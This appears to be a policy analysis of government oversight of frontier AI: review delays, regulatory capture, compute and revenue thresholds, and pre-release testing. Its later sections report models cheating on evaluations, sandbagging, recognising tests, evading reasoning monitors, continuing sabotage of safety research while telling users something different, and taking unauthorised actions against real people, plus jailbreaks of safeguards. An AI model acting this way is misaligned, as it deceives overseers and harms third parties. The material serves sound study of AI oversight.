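The result assumes that the review doesn't change the date on which rivals catch up. If rivals also have to wait 30 days, that date moves too, and the lab may still get most of its four months, only later. The loss also shrinks if officials work alongside the company's own testers. If 20 of the 30 days overlapped with tests the company would have run anyway, the review would add ten days and cost about 8 per cent of the income. But the loss could exceed a quarter of the income if customers pay most in the first weeks.

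In 2024, Belfield expected compliance to cost little compared with development, partly because only a few companies could train frontier models, and only once or twice a year. He was considering the burden of the checks themselves, not lost sales. OpenAI's releases in September 2026 also came much faster than he had expected. If each model had needed a month's review, officials could still have been examining one when its successor was ready.

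Ball also thinks delay can make models less safe, because developers improve safeguards by seeing how large numbers of people use a product, and they cannot learn all of that in a laboratory. Delay also keeps useful tools from people defending computer systems. A limited release to selected customers can partly address this objection, but they may not behave like the general public. Ball warns that lasting limits could undermine investment in data centres, which companies are building on the assumption that they can sell AI almost worldwide. That risk comes from restricting access to perhaps a hundred companies with no end date, and it would be much smaller with a review that had a fixed end date.

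Labs would delay some releases even without government review. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* tied the speed of the company's work to its safeguards, and the company delayed Astra while it reviewed its safety practices. Only the delay that officials add should count against government review. Inspecting a lab need not add any, since officials can read records and question staff while the company keeps releasing models. This is one reason Ball prefers continuous audits of a lab to government examination of each model.

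### Skill and capture

An official who does not understand a model may approve a dangerous one or hold up a harmless one. In June, Ball wrote that he knew nobody in the Trump administration with experience of frontier AI. The administration had recently hired someone from the industry to run CAISI and fired him within days. Ball also doubts that government can offer the salaries, computing power and freedom that the best technical people expect.

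More money and more flexible hiring rules would help governments recruit technical staff, which Britain has shown is possible. But skilled testers still make mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access and were running it without its safeguards against hacking. Each additional body that runs such tests adds to the risk of an accident.

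Even expert companies miss problems. Anthropic admits that it later found more serious behaviour than its audits before release had indicated. Officials can therefore be useful without being better than the company, provided that they catch some of what it misses. The danger is that the public will take their approval as proof of safety.

Capture means that a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. This can happen when companies shape the rules to suit themselves or when inspectors grow too close to the people they inspect. Ball would start with the labs' own safety plans and have independent bodies check whether the labs follow them. He concedes that critics could object to auditing companies against promises they wrote themselves, but replies that nobody else can yet write better ones. That may be true of the first set of promises, which is a reason to let regulators add requirements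 as they learn. Otherwise, the largest companies will keep writing the standards they are audited against.

Regulatory capture could also shut out newcomers. To limit this risk, Belfield would regulate only the largest training runs, which might cover five to ten companies worldwide. He thought the cost of such runs would exclude almost everyone else anyway, but he admits that his proposals would be much less compelling if better methods made powerful models cheap to train. Ball expects the computing power needed for any given ability to fall sharply within 18 months, so a threshold that covers only the largest companies today could soon cover much smaller ones.

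Efforts to hire skilled inspectors can make capture worse. Most people who understand frontier models have worked at a frontier lab or could earn more by joining one, and Ball's own move from the White House to OpenAI is an example. Governments could require officials to declare conflicts of interest and wait before taking a job with a company they have inspected. OpenAI already has rules on both for the private assessors it began admitting in November, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Such rules protect inspectors' independence but make the job less attractive to the experts governments most need.

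### Whether any government should hold this power

Some people would object even to a fast, expert and independent inspectorate, because they do not trust any government with the power to block a model. A president could use it to punish a company that had criticised him, or demand favours in return for approval. A company refused without explanation cannot tell whether the reason is safety or politics. Ball complained in June that labs were in effect seeking permission to release their models when nobody, including the officials, knew what was required to get it. He does not accuse the administration of abusing the power, and he calls its security concerns legitimate.

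The usual protections against abuse are published criteria, deadlines, written reasons and a right of appeal to a court. These would make abuse harder, but they conflict with one of the main arguments for government involvement, which is that officials have access to classified information. If officials refuse a release because of that information, the company may be unable to see or contest the evidence. A government could have judges examine the secret material, but the company would still have to argue its case without seeing all of it.

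The risk of political abuse grows with the power the government is given. Inspectors who can only look and report might still leak trade secrets or harass a company with constant visits, but they cannot take its product off the market. A House bill unveiled in July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Someone who fears political abuse could support inspection and oppose that bill without contradiction.

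A related worry is that oversight would put too much control in one place, even if everyone involved behaved well. Ball thinks AI is more likely to turn out badly if only a few powerful groups, including the federal government, can use the best models. OpenAI similarly describes competition as a protection against concentrated power. Some supporters of regulation would centralise a great deal. Belfield suggests that governments could deny advanced chips to companies that refuse oversight, and explores a joint project, led by the United States and its allies, that would bring frontier training together in secure facilities.

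But keeping government out could also concentrate power. According to Mills, people at OpenAI and Anthropic are debating whether to stop releasing their future frontier models and use them only inside the company. If they did, a handful of executives would control the world's most capable systems, and outsiders would know only what those executives chose to tell them. Inspection could limit that power without handing it to the state, if the law let officials examine models and records but barred them from taking copies of the weights or using the models for their own purposes. The government could also give inspection to an agency that neither buys a lab's models nor decides whether it may release them.

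## Which companies and models are covered, and when a review begins

A law that lets officials inspect labs or review models has to define which companies and models it covers, and when officials may start. Legislators can base coverage on four criteria: the computing power used to train a model, the developer's revenue, the model's measured abilities, and designation by an official. The laws in force in the European Union and California begin with computing power, which a company can estimate before there is a model to test.

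### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models with "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a general-purpose model has them if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. That figure was still in the Act on 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and a summary in the National Law Review.

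The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rule of thumb for large language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and the tokens are the words and word fragments in the training data. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more. The rule suits "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token.

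Suppose a lab trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

The model's training compute is just above the EU's threshold and about an eighth of California's. If the lab tripled both the parameters and the tokens, the total would be 1.08 × 10²⁶, which is above both thresholds.

A company can also estimate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieve. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips running at half their top speed would need about 28 days to train the 200-billion-parameter model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, recommends that companies report both estimates, because a large gap may be a sign of misreporting. The Commission accepts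 an error of 30 per cent, so a lab could in good faith report 0.9 × 10²⁵, which is below the line, when the true figure was 1.17 × 10²⁵.

Compute thresholds cover expensive models from wealthy companies. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) puts the cost of reaching the EU's threshold at tens of millions of euros. Belfield estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so models of that generation are above the EU's threshold but below California's. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), outside analysts thought in October 2025 that only a few models had passed California's threshold of 10²⁶. But Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite growth in training compute of four to five times a year. At four times a year, a lab whose largest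 run used 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations would reach California's threshold a year later.

Whether to move these thresholds depends on their purpose. Erben and colleagues wanted the EU to raise its threshold to 10²⁶ and concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because the lower threshold covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Limited staffing supports their view. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when its enforcement powers were about to begin. But better training methods reduce the computing power needed for any given ability, so a government that wants to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability would have to keep lowering its threshold. A government could use two thresholds, a low one for notifying officials and a high one for a full review.

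### How models stay below the line

Both laws count computing power beyond the first training run. California's total includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The European Commission also counts the computing power a company uses to generate private training data, including samples it throws away.

Counting training compute works less well when one company modifies another's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, the second company normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 200-billion-parameter model, that would be 4 × 10²⁴ operations. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in pre-training, or less than about 1.2 × 10²³ operations for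 this model. A company could therefore train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests and remain far below the limit.

A model can also perform better if it uses more computing power on each task, by reasoning at length or by making many attempts and keeping the best. In an illustration from *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), an ability that would otherwise need 10²⁶ training operations needs only 10²⁴, because extra computation during use makes up the difference. That model would fall below both thresholds. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues that any measure of performance should include computation at the time of use.

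Adding the computation used to run a model to its training total would barely change that total. If a customer has the 200-billion-parameter model attempt a problem 100 times, using 10,000 tokens each time, the work takes about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, tens of millions of times fewer than training did. Yet the extra attempts may solve the problem, so officials would learn more by testing the model with plenty of computation for each task.

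Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a larger, stronger one, a method known as distillation. Suppose a model with 600 billion parameters writes a trillion tokens of training text, which takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Training a 20-billion-parameter model on that text and nine trillion other tokens takes another 1.2 × 10²⁴. Together these are less than a quarter of the EU's threshold, and the European Commission doesn't require the company to add the compute used to train the larger model. The small model will probably be weaker than the large one, but it may be much stronger than one would expect from its compute total.

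Erben and colleagues accept that the link between compute and ability has weakened, but still consider compute the best measure available before release. High compute is a good reason to examine a model, but low compute is much weaker evidence that no examination is needed.

### Revenue, capability and designation

Most of SB 53's requirements apply only to "large frontier developers", meaning those that pass the compute test and had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An earlier version of the bill set the figure at $100 million, according to the California Assembly (2025). The revenue test covers companies that can afford to comply, including those that earn their money from something other than AI. It excludes a start-up that has raised $5 billion but has no revenue, however capable its model is. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a company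 that first passes $500 million in 2026 becomes "large" only in January 2027.

AGORA's text counts the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control, so a company could not avoid the revenue test by putting its lab in a subsidiary with little income. A lab could still avoid it by postponing sales or letting a partner it does not control collect the money. California's legislators acknowledged that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state might then need another law. Revenue is a sensible basis for deciding who should pay for a yearly audit, but it is a poor guide to whose model needs testing.

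A capability test addresses the actual concern more directly, because it can catch a cheap model that is good at hacking and leave out an expensive one that is not. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use capability thresholds in their own safety policies to decide when a model needs stronger protection, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes, and the American executive order uses a classified threshold for hacking ability. But nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) objects that tests for known dangers miss unknown ones. A company that runs its own tests could also keep the score just under the threshold by giving its model poor tools or too few attempts, so officials would need to set the test conditions or repeat some of the tests.

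Designation covers models that the other tests miss. The Commission can decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, that a model below 10²⁵ operations belongs with the most advanced. It could designate a distilled model this way, but only if it knew the model existed. Under the European Commission's guidelines, companies are obliged to report a model almost solely because of its computing power, so a developer below the threshold could avoid attention by publishing few test results. Designation is also the test most open to lobbying by companies and favouritism by officials. Companies have some protection because they can ask for a reassessment after six months if they have new reasons, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*.

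A company whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is an exception and does not pose systemic risks. The company must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Promising good safeguards does not help its case, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage the risk, not as proof that the model poses none.

California gives officials less discretion. According to the California Assembly, legislators removed a power for the Attorney General to adjust which developers the bill covered. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027, which would take effect only if the legislature passed them. That protects companies from arbitrary decisions, but training compute could grow several times over before the legislature votes on a new definition.

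Researchers working for the Commission have also suggested counting a model's users, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. That would identify models with a wide influence on society, but a powerful model used only by 500 employees of its lab would score close to zero.

The four tests work best in combination. Officials can use compute to learn that a model is coming, capability tests to decide how closely to examine it, and designation to handle exceptions.

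### When a review could begin

A government also has to choose when its officials may start work, and could choose more than one of these points.

| Review begins | What officials could examine | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The training plan, the chips and the security of the site | What the model can actually do |
| Before internal deployment | The trained model, and which staff and systems it will reach | Product filters that engineers have yet to build |
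| Before access for selected partners | The model and the terms on which partners may use it | Anything that went wrong during earlier use by staff |
| Before public release | Something close to the finished product | Earlier internal use, and models the company never sells |
| After a major update | The changed model and the record of its use | Harm before the update |

Tying review to public release gives officials a clear date and lets them test roughly what customers will get. But a law based on public release would not have required a review of the unreleased prototype involved in the Hugging Face break-in. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses the incident to argue that outsiders need to examine how labs use their own models. A release-based law could also encourage secrecy, since a lab could avoid review of its strongest model by keeping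 it for its own staff.

California's SB 53 has part of this gap. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a company need not publish a transparency report on a model that only its employees use. Large developers must still give the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

European law may cover more internal use, but its limits are unclear. The European Commission considers a model's life to begin with its main training run and expects the company to assess risks from then on. It also counts a model as on the market if the company uses it for internal work essential to a service the company sells. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market, so a lab could argue that a model it uses only to develop the next one is still research. Ansari cites a legal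 analysis that finds only narrow exceptions for internal use, but he considers the practical rules undeveloped.

Reviewing every internal version would be impractical because developers change unreleased models so quickly. Gomez and colleagues warn that audits of such models may be infeasible. A better trigger for review would be a change in what the model is allowed to do, such as when a lab first lets it edit the company's code without a person approving each step. Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessment, with a targeted investigation after a serious incident or a material change. This would avoid arguments about when a review should begin, but it requires people who can stay at the lab.

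The point when selected partners get access is a useful intermediate time to begin a review, since the company can still cut off a small group of customers if the review finds a fault. The law has to define "partner" carefully. SB 53 does not count sharing a model as deployment if the main purpose is for a third party to develop or evaluate it, and a lab might be tempted to describe early customers as evaluators.

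Updates raise a similar problem. SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model, but large developers describe in their own safety frameworks how they decide what is substantial. A company could avoid a new report by splitting one big change into several small ones. To prevent this, officials could compare each version with the last one they reviewed rather than with the previous one. They would also need to consider new tools and permissions, since much of an agent's ability, Ansari argues, comes from the software around the model.

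### What notice before training would involve

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. Labs reserve chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate total compute before the main training run. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the two weeks begin then. The notice can be short. The lab with the 200-billion-parameter model would report 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations and explain how it reached the figure.

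Erben and colleagues would ask companies for more, with a first notice when the company decides how many chips to use, typically three or four weeks before training, and further notices after training and when the model is final. Companies would report the planned length of the run, the number and type of chips, how heavily they expect to use them and the basic design of the model. Officials could use this information to book testers and computing time, but Erben and colleagues concede that they would learn little from it about the model's dangers.

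Belfield suggests that notice could develop into a safety case, the structured argument that operators of nuclear plants submit to regulators, and eventually into approval of individual training runs. A refusal before training would rest largely on forecasts of what the model might do, which is a weak basis for stopping such an expensive project. Security is a better subject for an early review, because officials can inspect the locks and the network before training starts, and there will be something worth stealing before the review of the finished model begins.

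Officials also rely on companies to report their own training runs. To find undeclared runs, Erben and colleagues suggest keeping a register of large computing clusters, protecting whistleblowers and investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. Cloud companies could also identify their biggest customers, but it is unclear whether the AI Act authorizes officials to demand that information.

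### Models that anyone can download

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to ask a company to withdraw or recall a model, according to its publication *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. A lab that has published a model's weights cannot fully comply, because other people keep their copies, so the review has to finish before the lab publishes them.

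Open-weight models also need a broader review. Ansari points out that fine-tuning can remove a model's built-in safeguards, and that the provider's controls stop working once people run the model on their own machines. Reviewers should therefore test an open-weight model without its safeguards and after some further training on dangerous tasks, and allow for better tools that users may attach to it in a year or two. A lab could first offer the model through its own servers and publish the weights some months later, which would give everyone time to find faults. However, customers could not freely alter the weights on those servers, so the trial would reveal little about what people might do with the published version.

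The AI Act excuses some open-source developers from paperwork, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Small models below the compute threshold, such as the 20-billion-parameter copy, are harder to regulate. The developer of such a model could publish its weights without notifying anyone, and officials who later designated the model could not withdraw it. A government could set a lower compute threshold for developers who plan to publish their weights, though this would bring many more academic and small-company projects under the law.

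## How a government tests a model before release

In November and December 2024, the British and American institutes published joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, according to UK AISI's index of its work. Testers have since had to make their tests much harder. UK AISI started in 2023 by asking models questions in a chat window, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. By 2026 it was directing models to attack simulated company networks.

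### One review, step by step

Where testing is voluntary, a review starts with an agreement between the government and the company. CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI provide for tests before and after release and for joint research, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Brundage and colleagues write that companies usually grant outsiders access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. A company can also influence when a test happens, what it covers and what the tester publishes, so a favourable result is hard to interpret without knowing the terms. In August the White House completed a framework for voluntary tests of models' hacking ability, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The framework could make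 the terms more uniform.

The company then hands over a version of the model. Training produces checkpoints, or saved copies of the model at different stages, and testers may need more than one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on its June models, describes two products built on the same weights. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with filters against misuse for hacking and biology, while vetted partners got Claude Mythos 5 with the relevant filters lifted. Anthropic gave UK AISI early checkpoints of Mythos 5 so that the institute could measure its hacking ability. It also gave the institute the final version of Fable 5's hacking safeguards to attack, which let officials study how hard it was for a member of the public to get at those abilities.

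The two sides also have to agree on which risks to test. According to Pixelmind AI, a news site, CAISI's agreements focus on hacking and biological and chemical weapons, and let officials test in classified settings. UK AISI studies a wider range of risks, including fraud, persuasion and whether models would undermine safety research. The choice matters because a model that is poor at hacking may still be good at deceiving its users.

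Software can run some tests by giving the model hundreds of tasks and marking the results, but other tests need people. To find out whether Mythos 5 could help someone develop a new chemical weapon, Anthropic had seven chemists with doctorates work with the model and three work with only the internet. Outside experts graded their plans, and the group with the model did significantly better. With only ten participants, the trial could give only a rough idea of how much the model helped. A government that wanted firmer evidence would need more chemists and more time.

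Testers report what they find to the company, which may still be able to fix it. Within a few hours of getting access to Fable 5, UK AISI's testers found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that made the model answer single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of a longer attack, but not reliably through a whole attack. The institute called these "interim results from a compressed testing window". Anthropic published them in its system card and released the model on 9 June while the testing continued.

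Anthropic had expected its filters to withstand several days of continuous attempts by top experts to bypass them. UK AISI's early success does not quite disprove that, because answering single questions is much less dangerous than carrying out an attack. But the testing stopped at a bad time, since the testers were still making progress.

The clearest published example of a fix and a retest came after Fable 5's release. Amazon researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them, and the US government then restricted access to the model. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests, which blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they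 were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion, and the 99 per cent figure applies only to Amazon's technique. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests from programmers than the old one did.

Anthropic disputed how serious the original finding was. It gave the same task to eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them produced the same demonstration. A jailbreak matters less if it unlocks only what people can already get elsewhere. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are drafting a scale that would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. If a company and a government agreed on such a scale before a review, they would have less to argue about when testers found a jailbreak.

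The last step is publication. UK AISI publishes its own accounts of many tests, but some findings, such as those on Fable 5, first appear in the company's system card. Outsiders can check only part of such a document. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, concludes that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the card's headline results.

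### What each level of access lets a tester conclude

In 2024, Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued that testers cannot audit a model rigorously if they can only send it questions and read its answers. Government testers now often get more access than that, though not from every company or for every model.

| Access | What a tester can find out | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | What an ordinary user can get from the product | Whether the model has abilities that its safeguards conceal |
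| A version with safeguards removed | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards | Whether the model did its best |
| The model's written reasoning | Whether it considered cheating or suspected a test | Anything that affected its behaviour but that it did not write down |
| The weights | Whether safeguards survive further training, and some of what happens inside the model | How to interpret much of what happens inside |

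One of Anthropic's own tests shows how a product can differ from the model underneath. The company had its model try to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. With safeguards on, Fable 5's filters intervened in 407 of 410 attempts. Mythos 5, tested with safeguards off, ran code of its choosing on more than half of the targets. Someone testing only the product would have learned that the filters worked well but almost nothing about what a thief could do with the weights.

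To remove the safeguards, the company can switch off the classifiers, which are separate from the model, and can also supply a version that hasn't been trained to refuse. UK AISI can have developers switch off their classifiers for its tests. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers models from several stages of development, non-public configurations and data about its classifiers. Charnock and colleagues found that outside testers still typically work through an interface the company runs, though some have tested versions without refusals or the company's best internal models.

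Many models write out their reasoning as they work, and this can reveal things the final answer does not. According to UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the institute could read the raw reasoning of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. Where the institute could read the reasoning, it found models that considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. It also found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning.

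OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that models of this class could evade the systems that monitor their reasoning, mostly when testers had instructed them to try. OpenAI had seen no sign of messages hidden inside ordinary text. A plan to cheat in a model's written reasoning is therefore good evidence against the model, but the absence of anything suspicious is much weaker evidence in its favour.

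Testers who have a model's weights can train it further and study its inner workings, as anyone can with an open-weight model. In October UK AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. The removal worked well as a safeguard but would not necessarily survive further training, and the institute could not have tested that by asking questions.

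For closed models, much of this work happens inside the company. Anthropic examined Mythos 5's internal activity and found that the model could represent a reckless action as a transgression while carrying it out. A government would need similar access to check the finding. Companies have good reason to hesitate to hand over the weights, but officials could run many of the same analyses on the company's machines without taking a copy.

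### What government tests have found

One of UK AISI's two main kinds of hacking test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a small system and find a hidden string of characters. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, succeeded at them 73 per cent of the time.

A cyber range is a simulated network in which an attacker has to link many such steps together. The institute's "The Last Ones" imitates a 32-step attack on a company, from looking around the network to taking it over, and would take a person about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" imitates an industrial control system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and Anthropic's June system card give these results:

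| Model | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint tested | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts | Not solved |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | Solved in 6 of 10 attempts | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts | Not solved |
| Mythos 5, early checkpoints | Solved in 6 of 10 attempts | Not solved |

A model that succeeds in three of ten attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so the table does not reliably show which model is best. It is much better evidence that all the models in it can sometimes complete a long attack by themselves.

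The ranges are also easier than most real targets. They have no defenders who respond to an attack, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. By June the institute had a harder range, with antivirus software on every machine and other basic protections. No model had completed it, though the best attempts reached step 21 of 23.

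UK AISI stated how much computation it allowed Mythos Preview to use, but not how many days it had to run the tests. Anthropic did not sell the model generally, giving it only to selected partners for defensive work. It attributed this decision to the model's large increase in capabilities, so the government's results may have confirmed the decision rather than caused it.

Other tests measure how a model tends to behave. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* tested four Claude models, including pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, in 297 scenarios where they worked as research agents inside an AI company. None of the models sabotaged the research unprompted. The testers then gave each model a record of work in which sabotage had already begun, as though the model had taken over from another agent. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage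 7 per cent of the time and the older Opus 4.6 did so 3 per cent of the time, while Opus 4.7 never did.

When Mythos Preview continued sabotage and the earlier record contained reasoning about it, what the model told users differed from its private reasoning in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 5 to 8 per cent for the older models. UK AISI could not explain the difference, and its account does not mention the length of the tests or any change Anthropic made in response. The takeover in the test is artificial, but companies do pass work from one model to another, so the result deserves attention.

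A company's tests and a government's can give different results. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra through a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, and its monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often as they had for GPT-5.6 Sol. On 28 September, some weeks after the release, UK AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on. Both results could be correct, because a model can behave better on average and still be worse in one dangerous respect. Officials who had relied on the company's average would have missed the increase in supply-chain attacks.

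In 2026 CAISI published several detailed reports on Chinese models. Before testing DeepSeek V4 Pro, it committed to a set of benchmarks, or standard tests. The model was roughly level with the best American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but behind them on CAISI's. In July CAISI judged another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the previous December. People could already download both Chinese models, so these were not pre-release reviews. But the difference between DeepSeek's results on the two sets of benchmarks is a good reason to let officials choose their own tests, and to make them choose before they see any results.

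### Why a clean result proves little by itself

Testers can miss a danger by chance. If a model succeeds at an attack in 5 per cent of attempts, the probability that it fails ten times in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. Testers would need about 60 attempts to bring the probability of never seeing the attack succeed below 5 per cent.

The same reasoning applies to the 297 scenarios in which UK AISI found no unprompted sabotage. If each scenario was an independent trial, the result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 per cent. At that rate, a company that gave its models 10,000 similar tasks could see about 100 cases of sabotage. This estimate also assumes that the scenarios resemble the company's real work and that the models behave the same way in both.

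Short reviews leave testers little time to check their results, including whether a model cheated. In a UK AISI study, every model tried to cheat in some of the hacking exercises, at rates between 7.8 and 14.1 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems outside the exercise. CAISI has encountered cheating too, as Hamin and Edelman describe in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*.

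Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, and models did not reliably admit to it when asked, so testers have to read through records of a model's work before they trust its score. UK AISI warns that faster release schedules may leave outside testers without time for this checking. The institute could not check Mythos 5.1 before its launch on 1 September because Anthropic did not provide the model beforehand, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

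Earlier access would help testers most. Anthropic has promised American officials wider early access to its models and safeguards, along with computing power and technical staff to work alongside them. Testers can also save time by using software to scan for cheating and by concentrating their attempts where the results are least certain. UK AISI has published a tool that stops a test once an estimate is precise enough.

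A model may fail a task it could have done because testers gave it poor tools or stopped it too soon. UK AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it compares them over time, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do. In one set of exercises, GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest tasks with that limit, and at all six without it. In the cyber ranges, the limit was 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that point.

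Besides allowing more computation and better tools, a tester can report how the score changes as the budget grows. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, officials know they have not found the model's limit. Testers may also run out of difficult tasks. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, even with the smaller budget, so the exercises could no longer measure how much more it could do.

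The model itself may hold back during testing, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic noticed that a version of Mythos 5 without the usual refusals still considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of its biology tasks, but did not think this changed its conclusions. UK AISI has compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging, but testers who have only the model's answers will struggle to tell whether it cannot do a task or has not tried.

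**Models that recognise a test.** A model that can tell a test from real use may behave better during the test. Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. All four models in UK AISI's sabotage study could reliably distinguish its scenarios from real use when testers asked them to. This does not prove that they noticed unprompted or that noticing changed their behaviour, but officials cannot assume that good behaviour in a test will continue after release.

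Keeping the test environment anonymous is difficult. In an experiment that UK AISI described in April, an agent inside one of its closed test systems identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its operators was and reconstructed part of its research history, even though the institute had taken precautions against this.

Testers can make their scenarios more realistic by basing them on real work, as OpenAI did with its coding tasks. Anthropic has also tried suppressing the signals inside Mythos 5 that correspond to awareness of a test, then observing how the model behaves. An outside tester would need access to the model's inner workings to repeat that experiment. Records of what the model does after release provide another check, but they come too late to inform the decision to release it.

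**A released version that differs from the tested one.** A model can change a lot during development. UK AISI first found that Mythos Preview could not solve "Cooling Tower", but a later checkpoint solved it three times in ten, so anyone relying on the first result would have underestimated the model.

Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 had a similar gap. Its biology experts generally worked with an earlier checkpoint that lacked the usual refusals. The company expected the final model to have broadly similar dangerous abilities but did not compare the two directly. Anthropic also changed Fable 5's safeguards after release. By 11 June, two days after the launch, it had altered how one of them worked, and it added the new hacking classifier before the model returned on 1 July.

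Officials could ask the company to identify the exact version it intends to release, then repeat a short set of tests on it. Brundage and colleagues propose that findings include the assumptions behind them and expire automatically when those no longer hold. They also propose continuous automated checks for changes in the software that customers use. These checks would work well for a filter that customers can reach, but not for a model that only the company's staff can use.

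### When a realistic test causes harm

The best conditions for finding out what a model can do are also the most dangerous. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) details the August disclosure about Mythos 5's unauthorised actions. The institute had run a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models, with internet access and without the developers' hacking classifiers. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

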